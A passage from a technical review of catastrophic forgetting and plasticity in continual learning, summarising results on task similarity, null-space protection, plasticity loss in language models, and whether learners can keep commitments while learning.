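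Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what the network learned from the first task. Training only on animals doesn't push a network to represent vehicles differently, so its representations of all later tasks are fairly similar to those of the first, and the slightly less similar task causes more forgetting. A network trained on animals and vehicles together represents them differently, so learning new animals interferes little with what it learned about vehicles. On this view, how similar two tasks are depends on the network and its previous training.

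They tested the explanation by adding an "other" category to a two-category first task and filling it with images from classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. They also varied similarity gradually by making the second task a blend of the first task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

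A third experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. The network learned six broad classes, and then the researchers changed the animals in two of them. In the medium-sized mammals class, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines. In the small mammals class, shrews and squirrels replaced hamsters and mice. Of the four unchanged classes, the network forgot large carnivores (bears and leopards) most, and electrical devices, food containers and vehicles less.

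To explain the peak, Ramasesh and colleagues analyze a network whose features stay frozen after the first task. They prove that the change in any old output is at most the learning rate times the overlap between the old and new features times the size of the new task's loss gradients. Forgetting therefore requires overlap, but overlap alone does not cause it. If the second task is identical to the first, the overlap is large but the network only continues its earlier training. They tested the role of overlap by rotating the second task's frozen features away from those of the first, which reduced forgetting.

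The networks were small by today's standards, and each test of similarity involved only two tasks. The results support a pattern, but don't show how large the effect would be in a modern system.

Another of their results fits the evidence that the layers near the output cause most of the forgetting. After the second task, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal activity for first-task images. Its accuracy was 76% for ResNet and 79% for VGG, about one percentage point below the accuracy before forgetting, and 80% for DenseNet, about seven points below. Most of the useful features were still present, but the network no longer used them correctly.

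### Shared features and shared readouts

A network's final layer, its readout, combines features into an answer. Two tasks can need the same features with different readouts, or different features with the same readout. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) gives examples of each. Sorting digits into odd and even could use the same features as sorting them into small and large. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features, but could use the same readout to turn those features into a number.

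In their model, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, which produces the correct answers. Each of the two tasks has its own teacher. The student uses the same first layer for both tasks but gets a new readout for the second, so the tasks can't conflict merely by requiring different answers to the same input.

Lee and colleagues first analyze the smallest case, in which each teacher has one hidden neuron and the student has two, so the student could imitate both teachers perfectly. They derive equations for how the student's error changes during training when the inputs have very many dimensions, and the equations match simulations with 10,000 dimensions. They measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights. The student forgets most at intermediate similarity, as in the image experiments. If the teachers are identical, the error on the first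 task rises quickly after the switch but then falls again. If their weights are perpendicular, the error stays flat for a while and then rises moderately. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can devote one neuron to each teacher more easily when the teachers are unrelated.

More similar teachers helped the student learn the second task at first. In the long run, though, only students whose teachers were close to perpendicular learned it well, while the others got stuck at a fairly high error. A student starting from random weights would have avoided this, so training on a related task can be worse preparation than no training.

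Lee and colleagues then simulate wide networks, in which they can vary the similarity of features and of readouts independently. The results depend on when they measure forgetting:

- The highest error at any time is lowest when the teachers have unrelated features and identical readouts. It is greatest in a narrow band where the teachers are very similar but not identical.
- The error at the end of training is lowest when the teachers are identical in both respects. It is greatest at moderate similarity.

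A student that learns the same task twice can therefore forget it temporarily. One likely reason is that the new readout starts untrained, and its large errors disturb features that were already good. Consistent with this, when Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new readout of their image networks for up to five passes through the data before training the rest, the networks forgot less of the first task and learned the second about as well.

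For most fixed values of one kind of similarity, forgetting peaked at an intermediate value of the other. When Lee and colleagues held the sum of the two similarities constant, forgetting was worst if they were about equal, so a single number for similarity can't represent the pattern.

### When only the correct rule changes

In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) return to linear models but define two tasks as similar if the true weights that generate their answers are close together. The inputs for every task are drawn at random from the same distribution, so the tasks differ only in their answers.

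They measure the error on new data, as the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. For two tasks with n examples each and a model with p weights, where p is larger than n, the expected forgetting without noise in the data is

(n/p) ‖w₁* − w₂*‖² − (n/p)(1 − n/p) ‖w₁*‖²,

where w₁* and w₂* are the true weights. Suppose that the model has four times as many weights as examples and that each set of true weights has length 1. If the tasks are identical, forgetting is −0.19, because the second task supplies more data for the same rule. If the true weights are perpendicular it is 0.31, and if they are opposite it is 0.81. Forgetting therefore always decreases with similarity, and there is no intermediate peak.

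With four tasks, making the first two less alike can instead reduce average forgetting if they are unrelated to the last two. However, the final average error across all tasks always increases when any two tasks become less alike. Forgetting can fall while error rises because a dissimilar first task makes the learner worse at the second from the start, so it has less to forget later.

The reversal also requires a fairly small model. In Lin and colleagues' formula for linear models, making the first two tasks more similar increases forgetting only if the model has fewer than about 2.6 weights per example. With ten weights per example, it reduces forgetting. They did find the reversal in a convolutional network on handwritten digits, where forgetting rose as the first two of four tasks shared more digit classes. If that network was as overparameterised as such networks usually are, their formula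 doesn't explain the result.

Their experiment with two tasks shows that a measure of similarity can also reflect conflict between the tasks. Each task was to decide whether a digit belonged to a particular set. The first set was 0 to 4, and the researchers varied how many digits the second set shared with it. Forgetting and final error both fell as the overlap grew. But when the sets shared no digits, the second was 5 to 9, so the least similar tasks required opposite answers for every image.

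The same theory predicts how task order affects forgetting and final error. With two copies each of two different tasks, alternating between them minimizes both. If one task is unlike all the others, forgetting is lowest when that task comes somewhere in the first half of the sequence, but the position that minimizes final error can be different.

### Why the size of the model matters

The peak at intermediate similarity also depends on how many weights the model has. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear model that learns one task and then a transformed copy of it. The copy has the same answers, but a random rotation scrambles a fraction α of the input dimensions. At α = 0 the tasks are identical, and at α = 1 every dimension has changed. This setup imitates permuted MNIST, a standard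 benchmark that shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits and keeps their labels.

They derive a formula for the expected forgetting with the least favourable data. When the model has vastly more weights than the task has independent examples, it simplifies to

α²(1 − α)²,

which peaks at α = ½. The formula for inputs that require the same answer explains why. In a space with many dimensions, scrambling a fraction α of them leaves the new input at an angle to the old one whose cosine is about 1 − α. Putting this into cos²θ (1 − cos θ)² gives α²(1 − α)², and α = ½ corresponds to the angle of 60° at which forgetting is greatest.

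Their full formula gives the following values, leaving out terms that vanish in large models:

| Weights per independent example | Half the dimensions scrambled | All dimensions scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

With ten weights per example, forgetting increases all the way to complete scrambling. At about 12, a dip in forgetting appears for very dissimilar tasks, but intermediate tasks cause the most forgetting only from around 19. Adding weights makes fully scrambled tasks cause almost no forgetting, but beyond ten per example it hardly changes forgetting for half-scrambled tasks.

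Goldfarb and colleagues explain the effect of model size by the geometry of random directions. With one example and two weights, a randomly chosen new input makes an average angle of 45° with the line through the old one. With many weights, random new inputs are nearly perpendicular to old ones, so learning them causes little forgetting.

This explanation is right for large models but incomplete for small ones. With one example and two weights, the expected forgetting is 0.875, and more than 95% of it comes from inputs turned by more than 90°. For these, the model must give its old answer to an input that points partly the opposite way. At 180° the linear model cannot satisfy both tasks, and learning the second moves the first task's output from 1 to −1. With fewer than two weights per example, the two tasks together also have more equations than weights, so they generally share no solution.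 The steady rise in small models therefore comes largely from pairs of tasks that no weights can fit, or that only distant weights can fit.

Goldfarb and colleagues also trained neural networks on digits after shuffling the pixels in a central square of each 28 × 28 image. They varied the width of the square from 0 to 28 pixels. A network with hidden layers of 400 neurons forgot most when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide. With only 20 neurons per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it. Results on handwritten letters were similar. The networks followed the linear model's pattern, although a network's width is not the same quantity as a linear model's weights per example.

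### Relevant features and conflicting rules

*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) combines both kinds of similarity in a theory of wide networks with several layers. The theory makes no assumptions about the data. In physics, an order parameter is a single number that summarizes the state of a complicated system. The order parameters in this paper summarize how two tasks relate.

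In a simplified version, the hidden layers stay fixed at random values and only the readout learns. Each task has a rule vector, which is the readout the network would learn from that task alone. The relevant-feature similarity, γ_RF, measures how far the rule vectors lie in feature directions that both tasks use. The rule similarity, γ_rule, measures how well the two rule vectors agree within those shared directions. If the readout changes as little as possible for the second task, the error on the first task afterwards is

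2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

The error is scaled so that a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. There is no forgetting if the tasks are identical (both similarities are 1) or depend on entirely different features (both are 0). If the tasks use the same inputs but have unrelated answers, γ_RF is 1 and γ_rule is about 0, so the error is 2, which is worse than always outputting 0. With one example per task and features of equal length, the formula reduces to the two expressions for same and opposite answers. The theory can therefore predict either that forgetting peaks at intermediate angles or that it worsens steadily as inputs become more alike.

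Shan and colleagues tested these quantities on photographs from CIFAR-100. Each task gave some images a random label of 1 or −1 and the others, the distractors, a label of 0. They varied how many images two tasks shared, how many of the shared images were labelled 1 or −1, and how many of those labels flipped between tasks. Forgetting after the second task followed γ_RF − γ_rule and did not depend on the total overlap between the inputs. Forgetting therefore depends on whether the tasks link the features that determine their answers to different labels, and sharing many distractors is not enough to cause it.

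Forgetting over a longer sequence is harder to predict from a pair of tasks. When every pair of tasks in a sequence was related in the same way, the error on the first task rose quickly and then levelled off. But two sequences with similar forgetting after the second task could differ greatly in forgetting later. The theory also predicts less interference in deeper networks.

The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026 has the same main results, including one for networks with a separate readout for each task. These networks forget much less, but as tasks become less similar, the networks go through a phase transition, an abrupt change at a threshold. Beyond it, a network retains the old tasks perfectly and fits the new training data perfectly, but completely fails to generalize on the new task. Shan and colleagues call this catastrophic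 anterograde interference, meaning that old learning obstructs new learning. Whether it happens depends on the similarity of the tasks and the amount of training data relative to the network's width.

This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the student learned the second teacher best in the long run when the tasks were unrelated. Their students saw a fresh example at every training step, so they could not overfit a limited data set, and they could change their features substantially. The failure Shan and colleagues describe is a form of overfitting to a fixed data set in a wide network. Both results may be right for their own conditions, but neither establishes that dissimilar tasks generally help or hinder new learning.

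### A test in reinforcement learning

All this work concerns learners that receive correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a learner instead chooses actions and receives rewards. In a master's dissertation, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for an effect of task similarity on forgetting in this setting and found no statistically significant one.

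The learner had to cross a network of connected points in as few steps as possible. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action at each point and updates it by trial and error. After learning one network, it trained on a second, which Graham made by shifting some of the locations that determined the first. In 100 trials, forgetting varied greatly, and the results suggested that it depended on some combination of similarity and complexity.

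The dissertation doesn't settle whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. A table has no shared features, so updating the value at one point doesn't directly change the values at others. It therefore lacks the partial overlap that produces the peak in linear models. Graham's measure of similarity compared positions and areas in the two networks, but the learner's task depended only on the connections. Forgetting was measured as the absolute change in performance, so even an improvement on the first network counted as forgetting. With so much random variation, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

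### Why the answers differ

| Source | Meaning of similarity | Where forgetting is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, one round | angle between inputs, with a nearby shared solution | 45° |
| Evron and colleagues, ten rounds | the same | about 13° |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | likeness of the tasks as the network represents them | intermediate similarity |
| Lee and colleagues, small networks | angle between the teachers' input weights | intermediate similarity |
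| Lee and colleagues, wide networks | shared features and shared readouts | high similarity at the temporary peak, moderate at the end |
| Lin and colleagues, two tasks | closeness of the true weights | least similar tasks |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, few weights | share of input dimensions that stay the same | least similar tasks |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, very many weights | the same | half the dimensions changed |
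| Shan and colleagues, one readout | shared relevant features and agreement of the rules | shared features, different rules |
| Graham | geometric likeness of two networks of points | no significant pattern |

The largest disagreement comes from how papers define similarity. Evron and colleagues vary the inputs while keeping a shared solution nearby, so tasks are harmless at both ends of the scale. Lin and colleagues keep the input distribution fixed and vary the answers, so even their least similar tasks do not use separate features. In their theory, the worst case is tasks with the same features but opposed rules, which they argue is what others call intermediate similarity. That reading fits the theory of Shan and colleagues, but not every experiment. In the angle formula, forgetting peaks at intermediate angles even when both tasks require the same answer.

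The researchers also measure forgetting differently. Evron et al. and Goldfarb et al. use error on the training examples, which learning a second task can't reduce if the first was fully learned. Lin et al. use error on new data, which a similar second task can reduce. Two identical tasks cause negative forgetting in their theory and exactly zero forgetting in the other two.

Which tasks cause more forgetting can depend on how often they are repeated and when forgetting is measured. Two tasks at 45° to each other interfere more than two at 10° after one round, but far less after ten. In the wide student networks that Lee and colleagues trained, identical tasks caused the least forgetting at the end of training, but not when forgetting temporarily peaked.

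Width matters most for tasks that have little in common. Goldfarb and colleagues note that the benefits of overparameterisation have appeared particularly on benchmarks that permute or rotate the inputs. Their formula predicts this. For fully scrambled tasks, forgetting falls from 0.119 to 0.010 as the model grows from 10 to 100 weights per example, while for half-scrambled tasks it stays at about 0.06. Ramasesh and colleagues found that widening their image networks, up to about ten times as many parameters, barely changed how much they forgot between two sets of CIFAR-10 categories. The linear model would suggest a similar result, since photographs of different animals and vehicles have much in common, but this doesn't prove that the same mechanism was at work.

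## What does a learner give up if it never forgets?

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to restrict updates to the null spaces of the old tasks, so that the outputs on those tasks don't change. Each new task shrinks the remaining space, which leaves the learner less freedom to learn later tasks.

### How protection fills a network

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses the same kind of projection as Peng and Vidal's linear learner, but applies it to each layer of a deep network. After each task, the learner records the main directions of each layer's inputs and removes those directions from later updates. Each layer then responds to old inputs almost as it did before, and so does the whole network.

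If a layer has 1,000 inputs and each task occupies 50 new directions, 20 tasks fill the layer, and projection then removes every further update. Störk tested this in a linear model with 24 features and two directions per task, which has room for 12 tasks. The old tasks stayed intact, and error on new tasks appeared when the count predicted. Tasks that share directions fill the space more slowly. If every task after the first reused 40 of its 50 directions, the layer would have room for 96 tasks.

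When a linear model's tasks all share a solution, running out of room to change the weights is harmless, because by then the learner has found that solution. But if a later task conflicts with earlier ones, a learner that never forgets can't compromise, because it gives absolute priority to whichever tasks came first. After tasks A and B, the two-weight model has to stay at (1, 2), so it outputs 2 on task D instead of 5. Half its squared error is 4½, compared with a total of 1½ for joint training on all three tasks.

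Deep networks give up more, because projection keeps every layer's response to old inputs fixed when only the final output needs to stay the same. This rules out changes to two layers that would cancel each other out. Projection also prevents later learning from improving old skills, as *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out, and it works especially badly when the tasks' inputs overlap a lot.

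Practical methods treat directions in which the old inputs vary only slightly as free, since otherwise almost none would be left. But *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space* (2022) warns that the space can still run out after a few tasks. It proposes activating few neurons at a time, so that each task occupies fewer directions. Störk's own method shares directions between tasks that agree and protects them only from tasks that conflict. When the space is full, it gives up the direction that the old tasks use least.

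A network can become hard to train before it is full, which *BISECT* (2026) calls "spectral starvation". Natural images tend to share their dominant feature directions, so new tasks barely use the directions that old tasks leave free. The paper proves an upper limit on the gradient that reaches the trainable weights, and the limit shrinks with the square root of the new inputs' energy (total squared size) in the free directions. If those directions hold 1% of the energy, the limit is a tenth of what it would be without protection.

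For example, suppose w₁ is protected and a new task has the input (1, 0.1). Raising the output by 1 then means raising w₂ by 10. If an old input was (1, 0.01) and the method ignored the 0.01, the output for that input changes by 0.1. Larger training steps could make up for the small gradient, so the bound doesn't prove the task is unlearnable. But they would also magnify small errors in the protection.

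### Networks that protect nothing also lose plasticity

A network can lose the ability to learn even when nothing restricts its updates. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two categories apart. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers measured only how well the network learned each new one. On early tasks it got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

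In another experiment, a network learned image categories five at a time and kept training on all the old ones, so forgetting played no part. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but it fell behind after 40 categories, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated robot lost its ability to walk even though its surroundings never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every attempt.

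Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random values. They conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component. Their image experiment is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In either case, a network can learn many tasks without losing plasticity.

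In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether the problem affects language models. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because knowledge of the other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

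Larger models lasted longer. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline began was roughly

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents the tokens. A model ten times larger therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. If its developer also gives it ten times as much data, it reaches the decline earlier in its training than the small model did. For a billion parameters the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Springer and others that models of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens. But the formula comes from eight models, the largest of which had less than a third of a billion parameters, and two of the eight fit it poorly.

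Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also mixed all eight languages together, so the kind of data never changed, and three small models still lost plasticity. Plasticity loss therefore doesn't require abrupt changes in the data, though they may speed it up. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of mixed text to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), plasticity loss was also less of a problem when tasks changed gradually.

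Nobody has found a single cause of the decline. The usual proposed causes are growing weights, inactive neurons, and attention heads that attend to almost everything or almost nothing. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured all three, and none tracked the decline in every model.

Remedies for plasticity loss can cause forgetting. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *FIRE* that resetting weights cautiously towards their starting values restores little plasticity, while resetting them aggressively erases useful knowledge. Their method instead replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one that stretches all directions equally. If a layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 0.2, it will multiply both by 1 after the reset. This preserves more than a random reset does, but it still changes the layer's outputs. Han and colleagues assume that the learner can retrain on its old data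 afterwards, so the method does not guarantee retention.

### Do stable networks learn less?

If retention and plasticity compete, methods that retain more should learn new tasks less well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in ten language models in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*. They compared how well each model retained old tasks with how much training on a new task improved its performance on that task. When they measured both by the model's actual answers, they found no consistent relationship. The correlation averaged −0.13, and its sign varied from model to model.

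They then measured how clearly the model's internal activity separated each task's categories, ignoring the output layer. With this measure, the average correlation was −0.74, and it was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and score.

Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. A higher score on a task just after learning it raises measured plasticity and lowers measured retention, whatever the reason for the higher score. A model whose features already suit a new task also has less room to improve, which counts as low plasticity. However, the same formulas gave mixed results for the models' answers, so they don't produce a strong negative correlation by themselves. The trade-off inside the networks is probably real, but −0.74 may exaggerate it.

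### A learner that changes its mind without forgetting

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that forgetting should be defined as the loss of information during an update, rather than as a fall in accuracy, since a learner may change an answer for good reasons. To measure it, they train the learner on data drawn from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they don't, the updates must have lost information.

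Consider a learner that estimates how often a coin lands heads. It starts with every bias equally likely, sees three heads in a row and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It now predicts heads with probability 0.8. After another head this would rise to 0.833, and after a tail it would fall to 0.667. The learner expects these outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and

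0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.8.

If flips follow the learner's own predictions, its prediction stays the same on average. A second learner might also predict heads with probability 0.8, but store only one weight and adjust it by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size of 1. Its prediction becomes 0.830 after a head and 0.643 after a tail. Weighted by its own 0.8 probability of heads, these average 0.793, slightly less confident than the original 0.8.

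Sanati and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner never forgets in this sense, even if its assumptions about the world are wrong. This is essentially because, under the rules of probability, its updated beliefs averaged over the data it expects to see equal its original beliefs. The only other update rule they know of with this property is never to learn anything.

A learner that forgets nothing in this sense can still lose old skills. Suppose a Bayesian learner with no initial preference sees one example from task A, which requires the output 1, and one from task C, which requires the output 3 for the same input. If it trusts both examples equally, it ends with the output 2. It has forgotten part of task A by the accuracy-based definition but nothing by this one, because it combined all the evidence correctly.

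The theorem also requires the learner to store its full posterior, the probability it assigns to every possible setting of the weights. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian starting belief, the posterior is also Gaussian. Storing it for 1,000 weights takes 501,500 numbers, as many as the exact record of the past. No comparably compact form is known for deep networks, and approximations reintroduce forgetting. Sanati and colleagues gave the same four data points to several linear regression learners in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner reached the same result every time. The results did vary with order for a learner that ignored correlations between the weights and for one that kept only a single best estimate.

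An exact Bayesian learner forgets nothing, but it can be permanently unable to learn something. Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility's probability by how well that possibility explains the data, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. A learner that allows only two possible probabilities of heads for a coin, 0.5 and 0.6, will never predict heads with a probability above 0.6, even after a million heads in a row.

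A learner can be slow to accept even a possibility that it does allow. Suppose the first learner sees 500 heads and 500 tails, and then someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 90% of the time. After 100 more tosses with 90 heads, the learner gives heads a probability of only 0.54. It needs about 3,000 tosses of the new coin to reach 0.8, because it assumes every toss came from the same coin. A Bayesian learner that considered a swap possible would adapt much faster by giving the older tosses less weight.

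Most practical learners are neither exact nor Bayesian, and for them some forgetting may help. When Sanati and colleagues varied the size of a small network and its momentum (a setting that carries part of each update over into the next), training was fastest at a moderate level of forgetting. They argue that too little forgetting slows adaptation and too much destabilizes it. But these settings also affect learning speed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that forgetting caused the improvement. They also measured speed only on the data the network was currently learning, so the results don't show how well it kept older skills.

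### The case for forgetting on purpose

Some researchers reject the goal of remembering everything. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) proposes judging a learner by its average reward over an unlimited future, given a fixed budget of computation. On this view, losing information that will never be needed again is not "catastrophic". An assistant that manages someone's calendar should remember lasting habits, but it can drop last month's travel plans.

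A quantity that drifts over time makes the benefit easy to calculate. Suppose the quantity moves at random by about 0.1 at each step, and the learner sees it with a random error of about 1. The learner stores one number and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation:

| Fraction | Long-run average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The best fraction is close to 0.1, since 0.01 holds on to old observations for too long and 1 keeps only the latest. A learner that gave equal weight to every observation so far would have an average squared error of about 3.3 after 1,000 steps, and the error would keep growing. Discarding the past does no harm here, because old observations contain almost no information about the present.

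Limited capacity is another reason to forget. Suppose a learner can hold 100 facts and sees a new one every day, and 90% of the questions it receives are about facts from the last 100 days. After 1,000 days, a learner that never replaced anything would know only the facts from the first 100 days, so it could answer at most 10% of the questions. One that always replaced the oldest fact could answer 90%.

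Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that this is the normal situation. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is much larger than any agent that learns about it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) formalizes this idea and divides an agent's error into forgetting and "implasticity", the failure to take in useful new information. In a suitably complex environment, an agent of limited capacity always has some error from these causes. If the environment also never stops appearing to change, an agent that stops learning must have error from implasticity.

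Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, agree that explicit limits on an agent can be arbitrary, but argue that an agent that is part of the environment it learns about is constrained however much its capacity grows.

The argument for forgetting depends on knowing what the learner will not need. For their memory bound, Chen and colleagues construct a hard sequence of tasks in which the last task depends on details that no earlier task required. Average reward can also undervalue rare skills, so a learner might drop an emergency procedure that it uses once in ten years unless its designer makes the reward for using it large enough.

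Defenders of stability can reply that they never meant keeping everything fixed. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ask a learner to retain useful abilities while remaining able to "learn, revise, and relearn". Freezing the agent would not achieve this, and replaying its entire past would need ever more storage or computation. A learner with fixed resources therefore has to choose what to keep and what to forget. Its designers may want to make part of that choice themselves by exempting some commitments from revision.

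### What joint training has that retention lacks

Researchers often assume that a learner with no forgetting and no loss of plasticity would match joint training. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting image collections at random into four equal parts and training a network on each part in turn. The parts had the same mixture of images, so the task never changed.

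To remove forgetting, they saved a copy of the network after each part and combined the internal features of all the copies. They then trained a new linear classifier on these features, using all the data. They did the same for three other learners, and the comparisons split the gap between sequential and joint training into three:

| Lower-scoring learner | Higher-scoring learner | Cause of the gap, according to Hess and colleagues |
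|---|---|---|
| one network, trained on each part in turn | saved copies, combined | forgetting |
| saved copies, combined | one network, trained at each stage on all the data so far | not seeing the data together |
| one network, trained at each stage on all the data so far | a new network, trained on everything at once | loss of plasticity |

The saved copies did better than ordinary sequential training but consistently worse than the network that trained on all the data so far. Hess and colleagues call the remaining gap the co-observation effect. It appeared in supervised training and in two methods that learn from images without labels. Reducing the combined copies' features to the number in a single network did not close the gap.

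A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates their explanation. A network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. It was then tested on telling odd from even in noisy images, which draws on both tasks. Joint training did better than the saved copies. Hess and colleagues suggest that a network trained on one task learns features that suit only that task, so saving them perfectly doesn't help if different features would have served both tasks.

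Replay can recover some of what is missing. It struggled to match the saved copies when it stored about 3% of each earlier part of the data, but matched them at 15% and closed about half the remaining gap to joint training at 30%. Methods that train the network to imitate an earlier version of itself, without storing old examples, did only about as well as the saved copies. Preventing forgetting therefore seems to be only part of the reason replay works.

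The experiments by Hess and colleagues don't show that the effect is unavoidable, though they call it a fundamental limitation of separate training. In linear regression, the exact record lets a learner match joint training without ever seeing the data together. Matching joint training depends on whether the learner's state keeps information that the current task does not need. Preserving every old skill is a weaker requirement than keeping a perfect record, and only a perfect record ensures that a learner can match joint training.

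The size of the effect probably also depends on where training starts. Hess and colleagues trained moderately sized image networks from scratch, and they expect the effect to matter less when a pretrained model needs only small adjustments. The results of Kim and colleagues fit this. They took pretrained language models that had learned a series of tasks and retrained only the output layer. This closed 96% to 99% of the gap to joint training for methods that use replay or imitate the earlier model, and about three quarters of it for plain sequential training. Most of the gap therefore came from output layers that did not correctly use features the models still had.

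## Can a learner be guaranteed to keep a commitment while it goes on learning?

A commitment is a property of a learner that matters too much to trade for new skills, so it must hold through all later learning. For example, a delivery robot should not run into people, whatever routes it learns next, and a chatbot that a school adapts for tutoring should not start giving out instructions for explosives. A low forgetting score doesn't ensure that a commitment holds, because the score is an average measured after training. A retention guarantee is a proof that the commitment survives an update.

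### When learning and a commitment are compatible

Let G be the set of learner states that honour the commitment. A learner keeps the commitment if it never leaves G, and it has full plasticity if it can reach a solution to any task it may meet. A learner that does both is in G whenever it solves a task, so every task it may meet must have a solution in G. If it must remain able to solve earlier tasks, every sequence of tasks it may meet must have a solution in G that works for all its tasks. With enough memory and computing time, this condition is also sufficient, because the learner can search G for a state that solves every task so far.

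No learner can therefore keep a commitment and still be able to learn every task, since one possible task is to break the commitment. Keeping a commitment and learning can be compatible over a narrower range of tasks, but a learner can still fail in three ways. Suppose the two-weight model has learned task A, so its weights are (1, 0), and its commitment is that the output for the input (1, 0) never exceeds 1.5. G is then the region where w₁ is at most 1.5.

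- **The task contradicts the commitment.** Task C requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0), so all its solutions lie outside G. No training method can help, and someone has to choose between the two.
- **Training misses a solution inside G.** Ordinary training on task B moves the weights to (2, 1), which breaks the commitment, although (1, 2) solves task B and honours it.
- **The written version of G is too narrow.** A cautious designer might freeze both weights at (1, 0). The learner then keeps its commitment but can't learn task B, which the commitment never ruled out.

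For linear models, *Generalized Residual Closure* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a learner can make any progress on a new task without disturbing its old duties. The test takes the direction that would reduce the new error fastest and, like Peng and Vidal's linear learner, removes any part that disturbs the old duties. The learner can make progress if and only if something is left, as it is for task B after task A but not for task C.

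A learner that must preserve task A may be able to improve on a new task without solving it. Suppose the new task requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0) and 5 for the input (0, 1). A learner with weights (1, 0) can reduce its total squared error on the new task from 29 to 4, but it cannot reduce the error further without changing its outputs on task A.

Li and colleagues also prove that protecting what an old behaviour has to achieve leaves at least as much room for new learning as freezing the way the learner currently achieves it. Task A needs only w₁ to stay at 1, so a designer who also freezes w₂ gives up task B unnecessarily. Li and colleagues warn that in a nonlinear model, an update that looks safe for an infinitesimal step may not be safe for a finite one. They therefore propose making an update permanent only if it passes an audit, and keeping the old learner otherwise. Their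 theorem that such a learner never gets worse is true almost by definition, and it does not show how to build the audit.

### Three guarantees and their costs

The simplest guarantee comes from never changing the weights that an old skill uses. Progressive Networks add a new branch of weights for each task, and PackNet prunes the network after each task and trains only the freed weights on the next one. Wołczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, point out that such methods prevent forgetting entirely but have to know which task each input belongs to at test time. Progressive Networks also need more memory for each new task, and PackNet can run out of free weights.

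This guarantee isn't enough to keep a commitment, because it covers only the frozen weights, and the new ones can still produce behaviour that breaks it. For example, a chatbot's new tutoring branch might explain how to make explosives even though its old branch would still refuse.

Confining updates to the null spaces of old tasks does not require a task label. It uses up capacity, and in practice the method also has to estimate the null space from data. Störk calculated what an imperfect estimate costs. Suppose the protected directions are off by a small angle ε. Random noise in the training steps then leaks into the old task, and its expected loss grows as

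½ η²σ² t r sin²ε,

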